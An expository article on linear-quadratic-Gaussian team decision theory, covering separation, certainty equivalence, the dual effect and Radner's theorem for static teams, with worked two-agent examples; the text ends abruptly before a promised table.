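# Separation and certainty equivalence in linear-quadratic team decision problems

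## Teams, noisy observations and quadratic costs

In team decision theory, a team is a group of agents who minimise one common expected cost, each acting on its own information. Power grids are a standard example. In *Information Structures in Optimal Decentralized Control*, Mahajan, Martins and colleagues (2012) describe a grid in which the decision centre at each generator has only local measurements but must regulate quantities that affect the entire network.

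The best-understood problems of this kind have linear dynamics and observations, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise (LQG). In an LQG problem with a single agent, the optimal strategy is to estimate the unknown state from the noisy data, then act on the estimate as if it were the true state. This strategy has two properties, separation and certainty equivalence. Separation means that the optimal action depends on the data only through an estimate of the state. Certainty equivalence means, more specifically, that the agent follows the rule that would be optimal with full information, using the estimate in place of the state. With several agents, either property can fail, depending mostly on who knows what, and when.

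### How a team differs from a game

Members of a team share one objective, while each player in a game has its own. Mahajan (2024), in *Meanfield games among teams*, adds that team members are therefore not strategic, since nobody gains by bluffing or hiding what they know. The economist Roy Radner (2018), one of the founders of the subject, places teams between the theory of individual decisions under uncertainty and the theory of games. A team has several decision-makers with different information, as a game does, but a single objective, as an individual does.

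Agents who share a goal can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and the cost is 0 if both choose right, 1 if both choose left and 2 if they differ. Both choosing left is an equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense, because switching alone would raise the cost to 2, but the team would do better if both chose right. Team theorists call a set of strategies person-by-person optimal if no agent can lower the cost by changing its own strategy alone. Much of the theory concerns the conditions under which such strategies are also optimal for the team.

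If the agents could pool their data at no cost, they would act as a single agent and there would be no team problem to study. According to Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, team theory was invented to bring the cost of information into the analysis. Earlier economists had justified decentralisation by the cost of moving information, but then looked for procedures that reached the same allocation as if that cost were negligible. Team theorists instead fix the amount of communication and look for the best the agents can do with it.

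Jacob Marschak posed the team problem at the Cowles Commission in Chicago in *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), as a first step towards a scientific account of organisations. He chose the team because it was "a particularly simple form of organization". In 1962 Radner solved the quadratic Gaussian case for agents who act once and cannot affect what the others observe. His article grew out of a Cowles discussion paper, Radner and Marschak's *Team Decision Problems* (1955). Marschak and Radner brought the economic work together in *Economic theory of teams* (1972). In control engineering, Hans Witsenhausen published a two-step LQG problem in 1968 in which a nonlinear strategy outperforms every linear one, and he went on to study how the pattern of information affects control problems. Ho and Chu's *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* (1972) then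 gave a single description of Radner's teams and the engineers' LQG problem.

### Two agents and one unknown

The state is the quantity that matters to the team but that its members cannot see directly. Each agent receives an observation, typically the state plus random noise, and then takes an action. Its strategy is the rule that maps what it knows to that action. The cost is a number that depends on the state and on all the agents' actions. The information structure specifies what each agent knows and when.

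An action is a number that an agent chooses after seeing its data. A strategy is a function from data to actions, and the team chooses all its strategies together before any data arrive. Each agent therefore knows the other agents' strategies but not their observations. In an example from Arrow, several managers each control the supply of one resource. A joint product needs equal amounts of every resource, and each resource also has a less valuable use elsewhere. If all the supplies were common knowledge, every manager would send the smallest of them to joint production. When the supplies are independent and each manager knows only its own, Arrow shows that each manager's best strategy is to send its whole supply or a fixed ceiling, whichever is smaller, with the same ceiling for every manager. The search over functions thus reduces to a search for one number. Such a reduction is not guaranteed,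 and much of LQG team theory consists of finding out when a similar one is possible.

The smallest LQG team worth studying has two agents and a single unknown number:

- The state x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.
- Agent 1 sees y1 = x + v1 and agent 2 sees y2 = x + v2. The noises v1 and v2 are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and x, v1 and v2 are independent.
- Agent 1 chooses u1 knowing only y1, and agent 2 chooses u2 knowing only y2.
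- The cost is the mean of (x − u1 − u2)² + u1² + u2².

The agents want their two actions to add up to x, but each agent's effort increases the cost. Because the actions are summed, each agent would like to know what the other will do. It cannot find out, but it can make an informed guess because both observe the same x through different noise. The team is static, meaning that no agent's action affects what any agent observes, whereas in a dynamic team some action does. If both agents do nothing, the cost is the mean of x², which is 1, and any sensible pair of strategies should have a lower cost.

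### Estimating, splitting and completing the square

Almost every result about LQG teams rests on three pieces of elementary mathematics, all of which the two-agent example can illustrate.

The conditional mean of an unknown quantity is its average given the data. It is also the least-squares estimate, meaning that no other function of the data has a smaller mean squared error. For jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero, it is linear in the data, and for scalars the multiplier is the covariance of the unknown with the observation divided by the variance of the observation. Here x and y1 have covariance 1 and y1 has variance 2, so agent 1's estimate of x is y1/2, with an error variance of 1/2. The observations y1 and y2 also have covariance 1, so agent 1's estimate of y2 is y1/2 as well. If y1 = 2, agent 1 estimates both x and y2 as 1. Pooling the observations would give (y1 + y2)/3 as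 the estimate of x and reduce the error variance to 1/3.

Because x and the noise are Gaussian, the conditional mean is linear in y1 and the error variance is 1/2 for every observation. Suppose instead that x were +1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives it the same mean and variance, and that the noise were unchanged. The conditional mean would then be the hyperbolic tangent of y1, which is nonlinear, and the error variance would depend on the observation. It would be 1 when y1 = 0 and about 0.01 when y1 = 3.

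A good estimate of x can be a poor action. If each agent set its action equal to its own estimate, y1/2 and y2/2, the mean square gap between x and the sum of the actions would be 0.5, compared with 1 if neither agent acted. But each agent's effort would add 0.5 to the cost, for a total of 1.5, which is more than the cost of doing nothing.

The error of a conditional mean is orthogonal to the data, which for variables with mean zero means uncorrelated. In the example, the mean of (x − y1/2) times y1 is 1 − 2/2 = 0. If it were anything else, agent 1 could use the leftover correlation to improve its estimate. Orthogonality lets one split a quadratic cost in two. For any action u that depends on y1 alone,

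mean of (x − u)² = mean of (y1/2 − u)² + 1/2.

The action affects only the part that involves the estimate. The 1/2 comes from not knowing x, and no action can reduce it. The lecture notes *Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* use this split to turn a cost on a hidden state into a cost on its estimate. With two agents, agent 1's estimation error is still orthogonal to agent 1's data, but it is correlated with agent 2's, since the mean of (x − y1/2) times y2 is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Because u2 depends on y2, the error is in general correlated with agent 2's action, and the split no longer works.

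Completing the square, finally, finds the best action by algebra. Take one agent who knows x and pays (x − u)² + u². Then

(x − u)² + u² = 2(u − x/2)² + x²/2.

The action now appears in only one squared term, so the best choice is u = x/2, which leaves a cost of x²/2. In the two-agent problem, the same step with u2 held fixed gives agent 1 the ideal action (x − u2)/2. Agent 1 knows neither x nor u2, so it must use estimates of both.

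### The model over time

Most applications involve a state that changes and an agent who acts repeatedly. The standard LQG model for a single agent is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

where x(t), u(t) and y(t) are now vectors. The matrix A describes how the state moves when left alone, B describes how the action pushes it, and C picks out the part of the state that the agent can see. The noise w(t) disturbs the state and v(t) blurs the observation; both are Gaussian, and they are independent of each other, of the initial state and from one time to the next. The agent chooses u(t) from its observations up to time t. Its cost is the mean of a sum over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, plus a final term xᵀQx, where Q sets the penalty for a state away from zero and R the penalty for effort.

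The Kalman filter, from Rudolf Kalman's *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960), computes the conditional mean of the current state given all the observations so far, without storing them. At each step it predicts the new state by multiplying the previous estimate by A and adding B u(t). It then compares the new observation with the one the prediction implies and moves the estimate by a fixed multiple (the gain) of the discrepancy. The discrepancy is independent of all earlier data, so it contains only the new information in the latest observation. Kalman and Bucy (1961) describe the method as combining two well-known ideas, the step-by-step description of a moving state and estimation as an orthogonal projection.

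The filter also tracks the uncertainty of its estimate. For a scalar state with A, C and all the variances equal to 1, the formulas in the Stanford lecture notes *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009) give an error variance of 1/2 after the first observation, as for agent 1 in the static example. The next disturbance raises the variance to 3/2, and the second observation lowers it to 3/5. After the third observation it is 8/13, and it settles at about 0.618.

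A Riccati equation does a comparable job for the cost, working backwards from the final time. It computes a matrix P(t) such that xᵀP(t)x is the lowest cost still to come from state x, for an agent who can see the state, apart from a constant that the noise adds. Each backward step completes a square, as the course notes *ECSE 506* show in detail, and the square also yields the best action, a fixed multiple of the state. With A, B, Q and R all equal to 1, P is 1 at the final time, 3/2 one step earlier and 8/5 one step before that. The corresponding actions cancel 1/2 of the state at the last decision, 3/5 at the one before and 8/13 at the one before that. The filter produces the same numbers forwards in time, because its error variance obeys an equation of the same form.

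With several agents, the term B u(t) becomes a sum, B1 u1(t) + B2 u2(t) and so on, and each agent has its own observations. The Kalman filter's prediction step uses the actions just taken, but agent 1 may not have seen u2(t). It then has to infer u2(t) from agent 2's strategy, so its state estimate changes whenever that strategy does.

*An approximate solution to the decentralized two-controller infinite-horizon scalar LQG problem* (Park and Sahai, 2013) studies a problem close to the two-agent example repeated over time. A scalar state grows by a factor a at each step, the two agents' actions add, and each agent sees the state through private noise and remembers only its own observations. When a is large, the cost of the best linear strategies can be arbitrarily many times the optimal cost. Finding the optimum seems out of reach, so Park and Sahai look for strategies whose cost is within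 a constant factor of it. For |a| ≥ 2.5, they prove that a small, explicit family of strategies always contains one. The factor they can guarantee is 150,000, though they expect the true gap to be far smaller.

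## Separation, certainty equivalence and the dual effect with one decision maker

Park and Sahai could only bound the optimal cost for two agents. With one agent, the same problem has an exact solution that a designer can compute before any data arrive. Four properties make this possible, and they are easy to confuse because the single-agent LQG problem has all of them.

### Four properties

Let the agent's data at time t consist of every observation up to t and every action before t.

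- Separation: some optimal strategy chooses u(t) as a function of an estimate of x(t) alone. The estimate is the conditional mean of x(t) given the data or, more generally, its conditional distribution.
- Strategy-independent estimation: the agent can compute the estimate from its data without knowing which strategy produced the actions.
- Certainty equivalence: if the rule u = φ(x) is optimal for an agent who sees the state, then the same rule φ, applied to the conditional mean, is optimal for an agent who does not.
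- No dual effect: past actions do not change how accurately the agent can estimate the state. Formally, the error covariance given the data is the same for every sequence of past actions, for almost every outcome of the noise.

Authors define "separation" differently. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) uses it when the optimal action depends on the data only through the conditional mean, and treats certainty equivalence as a special case. *On the Separation Principle of Quantum Control* (Bouten and van Handel) uses it when the action depends only on the filter, the quantum counterpart of a running conditional distribution. The difference matters when the cost is not quadratic.

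A common informal version of certainty equivalence is to replace every random quantity by its mean and solve the resulting problem. According to van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, the answer then depends on how the model is written. Suppose the state grows at each step by a random factor a, equal to 1 or 9 with equal probability. Replacing a by its mean gives a factor of 5. But the factor can also be written as c², with c equal to 1 or 3, and replacing c by its mean of 2 gives a factor of 4. The same system then has two different "certainty-equivalent" rules. Van de Water and Willems instead find the best action for each possible outcome of all the randomness, then average those actions given the data. In the LQG problem this agrees with the definition above, because an agent who could foresee the disturbances would add a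 correction for them that averages to zero.

Strategy-independence differs from the absence of a dual effect because it concerns strategies rather than actions. An agent that remembers everything always has a strategy-independent conditional distribution, even in nonlinear problems. By Bayes' rule, the agent weighs each possible history of the state by the probability of the data under that history. The strategy contributes only the probability of the actions given the earlier data, which is the same for every history and cancels. The actions themselves remain in the calculation and may well affect how sharp the distribution is. The argument requires memory because an agent that forgot y(0) but remembered u(0) would need its own strategy to work out what u(0) revealed about y(0).

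### Splitting the cost

The LQG solution comes from completing the square once per time step. Let T be the final time and W the covariance of the disturbance w(t). Start from P(T) = Q and work backwards with

S(t) = R + BᵀP(t+1)B

K(t) = S(t)⁻¹BᵀP(t+1)A

P(t) = Q + AᵀP(t+1)A − AᵀP(t+1)B S(t)⁻¹BᵀP(t+1)A.

The last line is the Riccati recursion and K(t) is the gain. For any x and u, multiplying out confirms that

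xᵀQx + uᵀRu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀP(t+1)(Ax + Bu) = xᵀP(t)x + (u + K(t)x)ᵀS(t)(u + K(t)x).

On the left are the cost of the current step and the later cost of the state that the action leads to, before the disturbance. The disturbance has mean zero and is independent of x and u, so it adds only trace(P(t+1)W) to the mean. Adding up the identity over all the steps, the terms in P cancel between neighbouring times, and the expected cost becomes

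mean of x(0)ᵀP(0)x(0) + sum of trace(P(t+1)W) + sum of the mean of (u(t) + K(t)x(t))ᵀS(t)(u(t) + K(t)x(t)).

An agent who sees the state sets u(t) = −K(t)x(t), which makes the last sum zero. An agent who does not see it can write x(t) = x̂(t) + e(t), where x̂(t) is the conditional mean and e(t) the error. Both u(t) and x̂(t) are functions of the data, and the error is orthogonal to every such function, so the cross terms vanish. Each term of the last sum splits into

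mean of (u(t) + K(t)x̂(t))ᵀS(t)(u(t) + K(t)x̂(t)) + trace(K(t)ᵀS(t)K(t)Σ(t)),

where Σ(t) is the covariance of the error.

The cost now has three parts. One comes from the initial state and the disturbances, and the agent cannot change it. The agent can make the control part zero by choosing u(t) = −K(t)x̂(t). The estimation part depends on Σ(t). If the actions cannot change Σ(t), this certainty-equivalent rule is optimal.

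The agent's actions cannot change its estimation error, because the agent can subtract their effect from its observations. Let y⁰(t) be the observations of a copy of the system with the same initial state and noise but no control. The first observation is the same in both systems. The agent knows u(0), so it can subtract CBu(0) from y(1) to get y⁰(1), and it can recover each later y⁰(t) in the same way. The controlled and uncontrolled observations therefore contain the same information. The actions shift x(t) and x̂(t) by the same known amount, so the error x(t) − x̂(t) is the same in both systems.

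Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, describe assuming without proof that Σ does not depend on the control as a common mistake in the early literature. The assumption needs proof because a nonlinear strategy might extract more information from the data than a linear one. In discrete time, the step-by-step argument rules this out because each observation reflects only earlier actions. In continuous time, the control responds to the data without delay and there are no discrete steps for the induction, so a rigorous proof takes considerably more work.

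### The three parts in numbers

In the scalar case from before, with A, B, C, Q, R and all the variances equal to 1, the agent now acts twice, at times 0 and 1. The gains are K(0) = 3/5 and K(1) = 1/2, and the error variances at these times are 1/2 and 3/5, respectively.

| Part of the cost | Optimal strategy | No action at all |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state and disturbances | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Control | 0 | 1.15 |
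| Estimation | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | 4.85 | 6.00 |

If the agent saw the state, the total cost would be 4.10, so the noisy sensor adds 0.75. If the variance of the observation noise rose from 1 to 3, the estimation part would rise to 1.23 and the total to 5.33. The agent would give its observations less weight when forming x̂(t), but the gains would remain 3/5 and 1/2, so it would respond to a given x̂(t) exactly as before.

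This separation is two-way because the estimator does not depend on the strategy and the decision gains do not depend on the noise. One can therefore design each half without the other, and both in advance. Athans (1972), in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*, used this to build a general design method for engineers. The designer first plans an ideal path as if nothing were uncertain, then builds a state estimator, and finally feeds the estimated deviations from the path into a linear controller. The method is only approximate for nonlinear systems, but Athans recommended it because solving the exact problem by dynamic programming required far more memory than computers of the day had.

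### Noise that is not Gaussian

The derivation uses three properties: the conditional mean's error is orthogonal, the disturbances are independent with mean zero, and the agent can subtract the effect of its own actions. These hold for non-Gaussian noise too, provided the dynamics and observations stay linear, so the optimal action is still −K(t)x̂(t), with the same K(t).

The agent generally no longer has a linear formula for x̂(t). In the earlier example, x is +1 or −1 and the conditional mean is the hyperbolic tangent of y. If one agent chooses u to minimize the expected value of (x − u)² + u², its best action is half the conditional mean. At y = 3 that is 0.50, whereas the linear rule y/4, which would be optimal for a Gaussian x, gives 0.75. Averaged over all observations, the loss is about 0.725 under the optimal rule and 0.75 under the linear rule.

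The error variance depends on the observation but not on the action, so there is no dual effect. Georgiou and Lindquist prove the corresponding result in continuous time for noise that can include jumps, using the exact conditional mean instead of the Kalman estimate.

### A paint factory

Economists arrived at certainty equivalence before control engineers did, through practical work. Klein, in *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, traces it to a team at the Carnegie Institute of Technology that worked on military research contracts in the 1950s. One of the team's cases was a Pittsburgh paint factory whose managers had to set production and workforce size each month without knowing future sales. The factory's records and the computers available were inadequate for finding the whole probability distribution of those sales.

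The team therefore approximated the factory's costs by a quadratic function, which was less accurate but gave a problem it could solve exactly. Herbert Simon, a member of the team, proved in 1956 that with such a cost the best first-period action is the one a planner would choose if the uncertain future values were sure to equal their expectations. A manager then needed only a forecast of average sales. Setting up the rule took three hours with a desk calculator, and each monthly decision took five minutes. The team compared the rule with six years of the factory's actual decisions and estimated that the rule would have cut costs by 8.5% a year.

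Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, generalised the theorem, again for the first period only. This restriction is natural because a planner can work out a February action in January as if the forecast were exact, but should solve the problem again in February, when there are new sales figures. In a later lecture, published in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil described the method as first maximising as if there were no uncertainty, then replacing the random variables in the answer with their expectations.

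The factory problem also had no dual effect. If production does not influence demand, no production decision can make demand easier to forecast.

### Separation without certainty equivalence

A quadratic cost penalizes a shortage and an excess of the same size equally. Real costs are often asymmetric, since losing a customer may cost more than holding extra stock.

Let x be demand measured from its usual level, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A single agent sees y = x + v, as agent 1 does in the two-agent example, and chooses a supply u. Each unit of shortage costs 3 and each unit of excess costs 1. An agent who knew x would supply x, at no cost, so under certainty equivalence the agent would supply the conditional mean of x given y, which is y/2.

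That is too little. Raising u slightly saves 3 per unit if demand exceeds u and costs 1 per unit if it does not. The two balance when demand has a 3/4 chance of falling below u. Given y, demand is normal with mean y/2 and variance 1/2, so its standard deviation is about 0.71. Its three-quarter point lies 0.674 standard deviations above the mean, and the best action is

u = y/2 + 0.48.

The average cost is about 0.90, compared with 1.13 for supplying the conditional mean. Separation holds, because the agent needs the data only to compute y/2. Certainty equivalence fails, because the best action includes a safety margin that exists only because the agent is uncertain. Two-way separation fails too, because the margin, and so the decision rule, depends on the sensor noise. With observation noise of variance 3 instead of 1, the error variance is 3/4 and the margin rises to 0.58.

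This example needs only the conditional mean because the error variance is the same for every y. If the noise variance were sometimes 1 and sometimes 3, and the agent knew which, the agent would have to act on the conditional distribution. An observation of 2 with noise variance 1 and an observation of 4 with noise variance 3 both give a conditional mean of 1, but the best actions are 1.48 and 1.58 respectively. With a quadratic cost such as (x − u)², the best action would be 1 in both cases.

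Theorems about this wider kind of separation followed in the late 1960s. Wonham's separation theorem (1968) covered linear systems in continuous time, with costs more general than quadratic ones. According to Georgiou and Lindquist, Wonham restricted the agent to strategies that are functions of the conditional mean and do not vary too abruptly with it, and proved that the optimum has this form. The proof needed strong technical assumptions, including as many sensors as state variables. Lindquist (1973), in *On Feedback Control of Linear Stochastic Systems*, considered only quadratic costs but allowed every strategy, linear or nonlinear, for which the feedback problem makes sense.

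Witsenhausen's 1971 survey, *Separation of Estimation and Control for Discrete Time Systems*, gave the general discrete-time account of separation, without assuming that the system is linear or Gaussian. A single agent who remembers all its observations and actions can compute the conditional distribution of the state without reference to its strategy, and can act optimally by basing each action on that distribution alone. Unlike in the LQG problem, the conditional distribution may be complicated, and there may be no simple formula for the optimal action. Witsenhausen also conjectured there that a similar structure holds for agents who share their observations after a delay.

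### Actions that gather information

In the factory and in the LQG problem, the agent learns the same amount whatever it does. The control theorist A. A. Feldbaum studied problems in which an action both moves the state and affects what the agent will know later, and he named this the dual effect.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated a small example. A state starts at 0 and follows

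x(k+1) = 0.7x(k) + b u(k) + 3.5 + v(k)

for two periods. The agent sees the state exactly and wants to keep it near 0 without large actions. It does not know b, the strength of its own influence, and has only a normal prior for it with variance 0.5. Since b is an unknown that matters to the cost, it counts as part of the state. The product of b and u then makes the dynamics nonlinear.

Suppose first that the prior mean of b is 0. A certainty-equivalent agent treats b as exactly 0, so it concludes that acting is useless and does nothing. It therefore learns nothing about b and does nothing in the second period either. Its average cost over 10,000 simulated runs was 24.10. The best first action, 1.67, reduced the average cost to 17.60. The agent gains by acting to see how the system responds, even though it does not know in which direction the action will move the state. Bar-Shalom and Tse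 call this probing.

When the prior mean is −0.5 and everything else is unchanged, the certainty-equivalent agent, which treats its estimate of b as exact, starts with an action of 5.30. The best first action is only 2.46, and it lowers the cost from 17.18 to 12.50. A large action multiplied by an uncertain b makes the state very uncertain, so a smaller action is better. Bar-Shalom and Tse call this caution. Certainty equivalence ignores both caution, which here calls for a smaller action, and probing, which calls for a larger one. Caution outweighed probing in six of the seven cases Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated.

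### Is the dual effect the whole story?

These examples suggest a general rule: certainty equivalence fails when actions affect what the agent learns, and holds when they do not. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, claimed to have proved it for a broad class of problems. The dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, but the sensor can be any function of the state and some noise. Their theorem has two halves:

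- If there is no dual effect, certainty equivalence holds.
- If certainty equivalence holds for every choice of the cost weights Q and R, there is no dual effect.

The first half follows from splitting the cost, because the only condition on the sensor in that argument is that the actions cannot change the error covariance. It extends certainty equivalence to some nonlinear sensors.

The second half is false, as Derpich and Yüksel showed 48 years later. The original argument was by contradiction. Suppose that u(t) affects the future estimation part of the cost. The certainty-equivalent action −K(t)x̂(t) minimises the control part, so to minimise the total cost for all weights, it must also minimise the future estimation part. But K(t) changes with the weight R(t) on the current action, and the future estimation part does not depend on R(t). A fixed function cannot have its minimum at a point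 that moves, so u(t) cannot affect estimation.

The argument has a gap when x̂(t) = 0, because the certainty-equivalent action is then 0 for every R(t). The estimation part could still depend on the action and have its minimum at 0.

Derpich and Yüksel built a three-step problem in which this happens. The state is a scalar with

x(k+1) = F x(k) + G u(k) + v(k),

where x(1) and the disturbances are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. At times 1 and 3 the sensor outputs 0 whatever the state. At time 2 it outputs only the sign of x(2). The agent acts at times 1 and 2.

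At time 1 the agent has learned nothing, so its conditional mean is 0 and the certainty-equivalent action is 0. At time 2 it will learn the sign of x(2), and the first action affects how informative that sign is. With F = G = 1, x(2) has mean u(1) and variance 2. If u(1) = 0, the two signs are equally likely and the error variance after seeing the sign is 0.73. If u(1) = 1, the state is probably positive, so a plus sign is less informative, and the average error variance rises to 0.94. If u(1) = 2, it is 1.41. The action therefore has a dual effect. But the sign is most informative when u(1) = 0, which is also the certainty-equivalent action, so that action is optimal. The certainty-equivalent action is also optimal at time 2, because there is no later estimate to improve. Certainty equivalence therefore holds for all weights despite the dual effect, which contradicts the theorem.

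The counterexample depends on a coincidence that a small change removes. If x(1) has a mean of 1 instead of 0 and all the cost weights are 1, the certainty-equivalent first action is −0.60, which leaves x(2) with a mean of 0.40. The sign would be most informative if that mean were 0, which would require an action of −1. The optimal action is a compromise of about −0.62, so certainty equivalence fails, though barely. The 1974 claim is still a good guide to typical problems, but it needs a different condition to be a theorem.

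Derpich and Yüksel's replacement definition concerns strategies instead of individual actions. The original definition requires that no sequence of actions, even an absurd one, affect the accuracy of the estimate. Theirs requires only that the average error covariance be the same for every strategy in some set that contains both an optimal strategy and the certainty-equivalent one. They prove that certainty equivalence follows, by the same backwards induction as in the LQG case. Because the average error covariance is constant over the set, the estimation part does not affect the comparison between strategies.

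Their example shows why the weaker condition is useful. Disturbances are bounded, and a sensor gives the exact state when it lies between −M and M, but a noisy reading outside that range. Suppose A, B, Q and R equal 1, and the initial state and the disturbances are at most 1 in absolute value. The optimal full-information rule then cancels 0.618 of the state at each step and keeps it within 2.62 of zero. If M is 2.62, an agent who follows this rule always sees the exact state and cannot do better. An action larger than 2M would always push the state out of range and make the next reading noisy, so there is a dual effect under the 1974 definition. Strategies that keep the state in range have no dual effect, and certainty equivalence holds among them.

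The new condition holds in every problem where certainty equivalence does, because the set can then consist of the certainty-equivalent strategy alone, with no other strategies to compare. The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient, though its necessity is trivial. To use it, one must find a larger set and have an independent reason to believe that it contains an optimal strategy. In the bounded example, the reason is that no agent can do better than one who sees the state.

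## One-shot teams: Radner's theorem and where certainty equivalence fails

The cost split that solves the single-agent problem fails in a team because one agent's estimation error is correlated with another agent's data. Radner solved the static team problem another way.

### The theorem

There are n agents. Agent i sees y_i and chooses a number u_i. The cost is the mean of

(sum over i and j of m_ij u_i u_j) − 2 (sum over i of z_i u_i) + a term that no action affects.

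The m_ij are constants that weight each product of two actions, and they form a symmetric matrix M. The z_i are random quantities, usually linear in the state, that determine what each agent would like to do. In the two-agent example, expanding (x − u1 − u2)² + u1² + u2² gives m11 = m22 = 2, m12 = m21 = 1 and z1 = z2 = x, with x² as the remaining term.

Radner's theorem (1962) has three conditions:

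- The team is static.
- M is positive definite, so the double sum is positive unless every action is zero. This makes the cost strictly convex in the actions.
- The z_i and the observations y_i are jointly Gaussian.

Under these conditions the optimal set of strategies is unique, apart from changes on events of probability zero. Each agent's strategy is linear in its data, with an added constant if the means are not zero. No other set of strategies is person-by-person optimal.

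The last part makes the theorem useful in practice, because strategies that no agent can improve alone are the team's optimum. This can fail without convexity. In the earlier left-or-right example, neither agent can improve alone when both choose left, but both choosing right is better.

### The proof

Hold the other agents' strategies fixed and consider agent i after it has seen y_i. Write E[a | y_i] for the conditional mean of a given y_i. The part of the expected cost that involves u_i is

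m_ii u_i² + 2u_i (sum over j ≠ i of m_ij E[u_j | y_i] − E[z_i | y_i]).

This is an upward-opening parabola in u_i, and its lowest point is where

sum over all j of m_ij E[u_j | y_i] = E[z_i | y_i].

This is agent i's stationarity condition. It must hold for every value of y_i, and there is one such condition for each agent. In the two-agent example, agent 1's condition is

2u1 + E[u2 | y1] = E[x | y1].

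Agent 1 therefore has to estimate agent 2's action as well as the state.

Now suppose that a set of strategies satisfies every agent's condition, and compare it with any other set. Let h_i be the amount by which agent i's action differs between the two. Since agent i knows only y_i, h_i is a function of y_i. Multiplying out, the switch to the other set raises the cost by the mean of

(sum over i and j of m_ij h_i h_j) + 2 (sum over i of h_i × (sum over j of m_ij u_j − z_i)).

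By the stationarity condition, the last bracket has mean zero given y_i. Since h_i is a known number given y_i, its product with the bracket also has mean zero. Only the first sum is left, and it is positive unless every h_i is zero, so the switch raises the cost even if all the agents change their strategies at once. As in the single-agent case, the proof relies on orthogonality, but the quantity orthogonal to agent i's data now includes the other agents' actions.

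Mahajan, Martins and Yüksel (2013), in *Static LQG Teams with Countably Infinite Players*, give this step in a form that also works for other convex costs. When all the agents start to move their strategies towards some alternative, the initial rate of change of the team's cost is the sum of the rates each agent would cause by moving alone. If none of those rates is negative, neither is the sum, and convexity then rules out a lower cost at the alternative.

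The argument requires the cost to be both smooth and jointly convex, as two examples without data show. The cost (1 − u1u2)² is smooth, and it is convex in each action with the other fixed. At u1 = u2 = 0 the cost is 1 and neither agent can change it alone, but at u1 = u2 = 1 the cost is 0. The cost 4|u1 − u2| + (u1 − 1)² + (u2 − 1)² is strictly convex but has a kink where the actions are equal. At u1 = u2 = 0 it is 2, and an agent that moves alone raises the mismatch term by more than it can lower the quadratic terms. If both agents move to u1 = u2 = 1, the cost is 0.

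*On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) describes Radner's result as applying to continuously differentiable, strictly convex costs, and notes that later work extended it to exponential costs.

The proof has not yet used the Gaussian assumption, which is needed only to show that the optimal strategies are linear. Take all means to be zero and try u_i = k_i y_i. For jointly Gaussian data, E[y_j | y_i] is y_i times the covariance of y_i and y_j, divided by the variance of y_i. Multiplying agent i's condition through by that variance gives

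sum over j of m_ij cov(y_i, y_j) k_j = cov(z_i, y_i).

These are n linear equations in the n unknown gains. Their coefficient matrix is the entry-by-entry product of M and the covariance matrix of the observations. By Schur's product theorem, it is positive definite if M is positive definite and every observation has positive variance, so the equations have exactly one solution. The resulting linear strategies satisfy every stationarity condition, so they are optimal among all strategies, including nonlinear ones. When actions and observations are vectors, matrix equations of the same form determine the gains.

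The optimal cost is the mean of the term that no action affects, minus the sum of k_i cov(z_i, y_i). This follows from multiplying each agent's condition by that agent's action and averaging.

### The two-agent example solved

In the example, the observations have variance 2 and covariance 1, and each has covariance 1 with x. The equations for the gains are

4k1 + k2 = 1

k1 + 4k2 = 1,

so k1 = k2 = 1/5. The optimal strategies are u1 = 0.2 y1 and u2 = 0.2 y2, and the cost is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.600.

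The agents could also reach this answer by taking turns responding to each other. If agent 2 starts by doing nothing, agent 1's best response is 0.25 y1. Agent 2 then does best with 0.1875 y2, agent 1 with 0.2031 y1 and agent 2 with 0.1992 y2. The error changes sign and shrinks by a factor of four with each response. Bagchi and Başar, in *Team Decision Theory for Linear Continuous-Time Systems*, call this procedure infinite second guessing. They prove that it converges to the optimum from any starting strategy in a two-agent problem where each agent acts continuously over an interval after a single observation. If the procedure starts from zero and the data are Gaussian, every response is linear in the agent's own observation, so the optimum they converge to is also linear.

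An agent that knew x would choose u_i = x/3. The certainty-equivalent rule replaces x with the estimate y_i/2, giving u_i = y_i/6.

| Strategy | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent acts | 0 | 1.000 |
| Certainty equivalence | y_i/6 | 0.611 |
| Optimal without sharing data | y_i/5 | 0.600 |
| Optimal with pooled data | (y1 + y2)/9 | 0.556 |
| Optimal when both see x | x/3 | 0.333 |

Under certainty equivalence, each agent contributes too little. Suppose y1 = 2, so agent 1 estimates x as 1. If both agents knew that x was 1, each would contribute 1/3. But agent 1 expects agent 2 to see y2 = 1, and the certainty-equivalent rule would then have agent 2 contribute only 1/6. Agent 1 should therefore contribute more than 1/3 to make up part of the shortfall. The same reasoning applies to agent 2, and when both adjust, each contributes 0.2 y_i.

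### How the gain depends on the noise

Let r be the price of each agent's squared action, so the cost is the mean of (x − u1 − u2)² + r(u1² + u2²). Let ρ be the weight on y_i in the conditional mean, so agent i's estimate is x̂_i = ρy_i. With noise of variance s, ρ is 1/(1 + s). Agent 1 expects agent 2's observation to be ρy1, so it expects agent 2's estimate to be ρx̂1. If both agents use u_i = g x̂_i, the stationarity condition becomes

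(1 + r)g + ρg = 1, so g = 1/(1 + r + ρ).

The full-information gain, 1/(2 + r), does not depend on ρ. It equals the team gain only when ρ = 1, which means there is no noise. When the data are very noisy, ρ is close to 0 and the team gain is close to 1/(1 + r), the gain an agent would use if the other did nothing. This is because agent 1 can barely predict agent 2's action, so its best guess is near zero.

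The next table sets r = 1.

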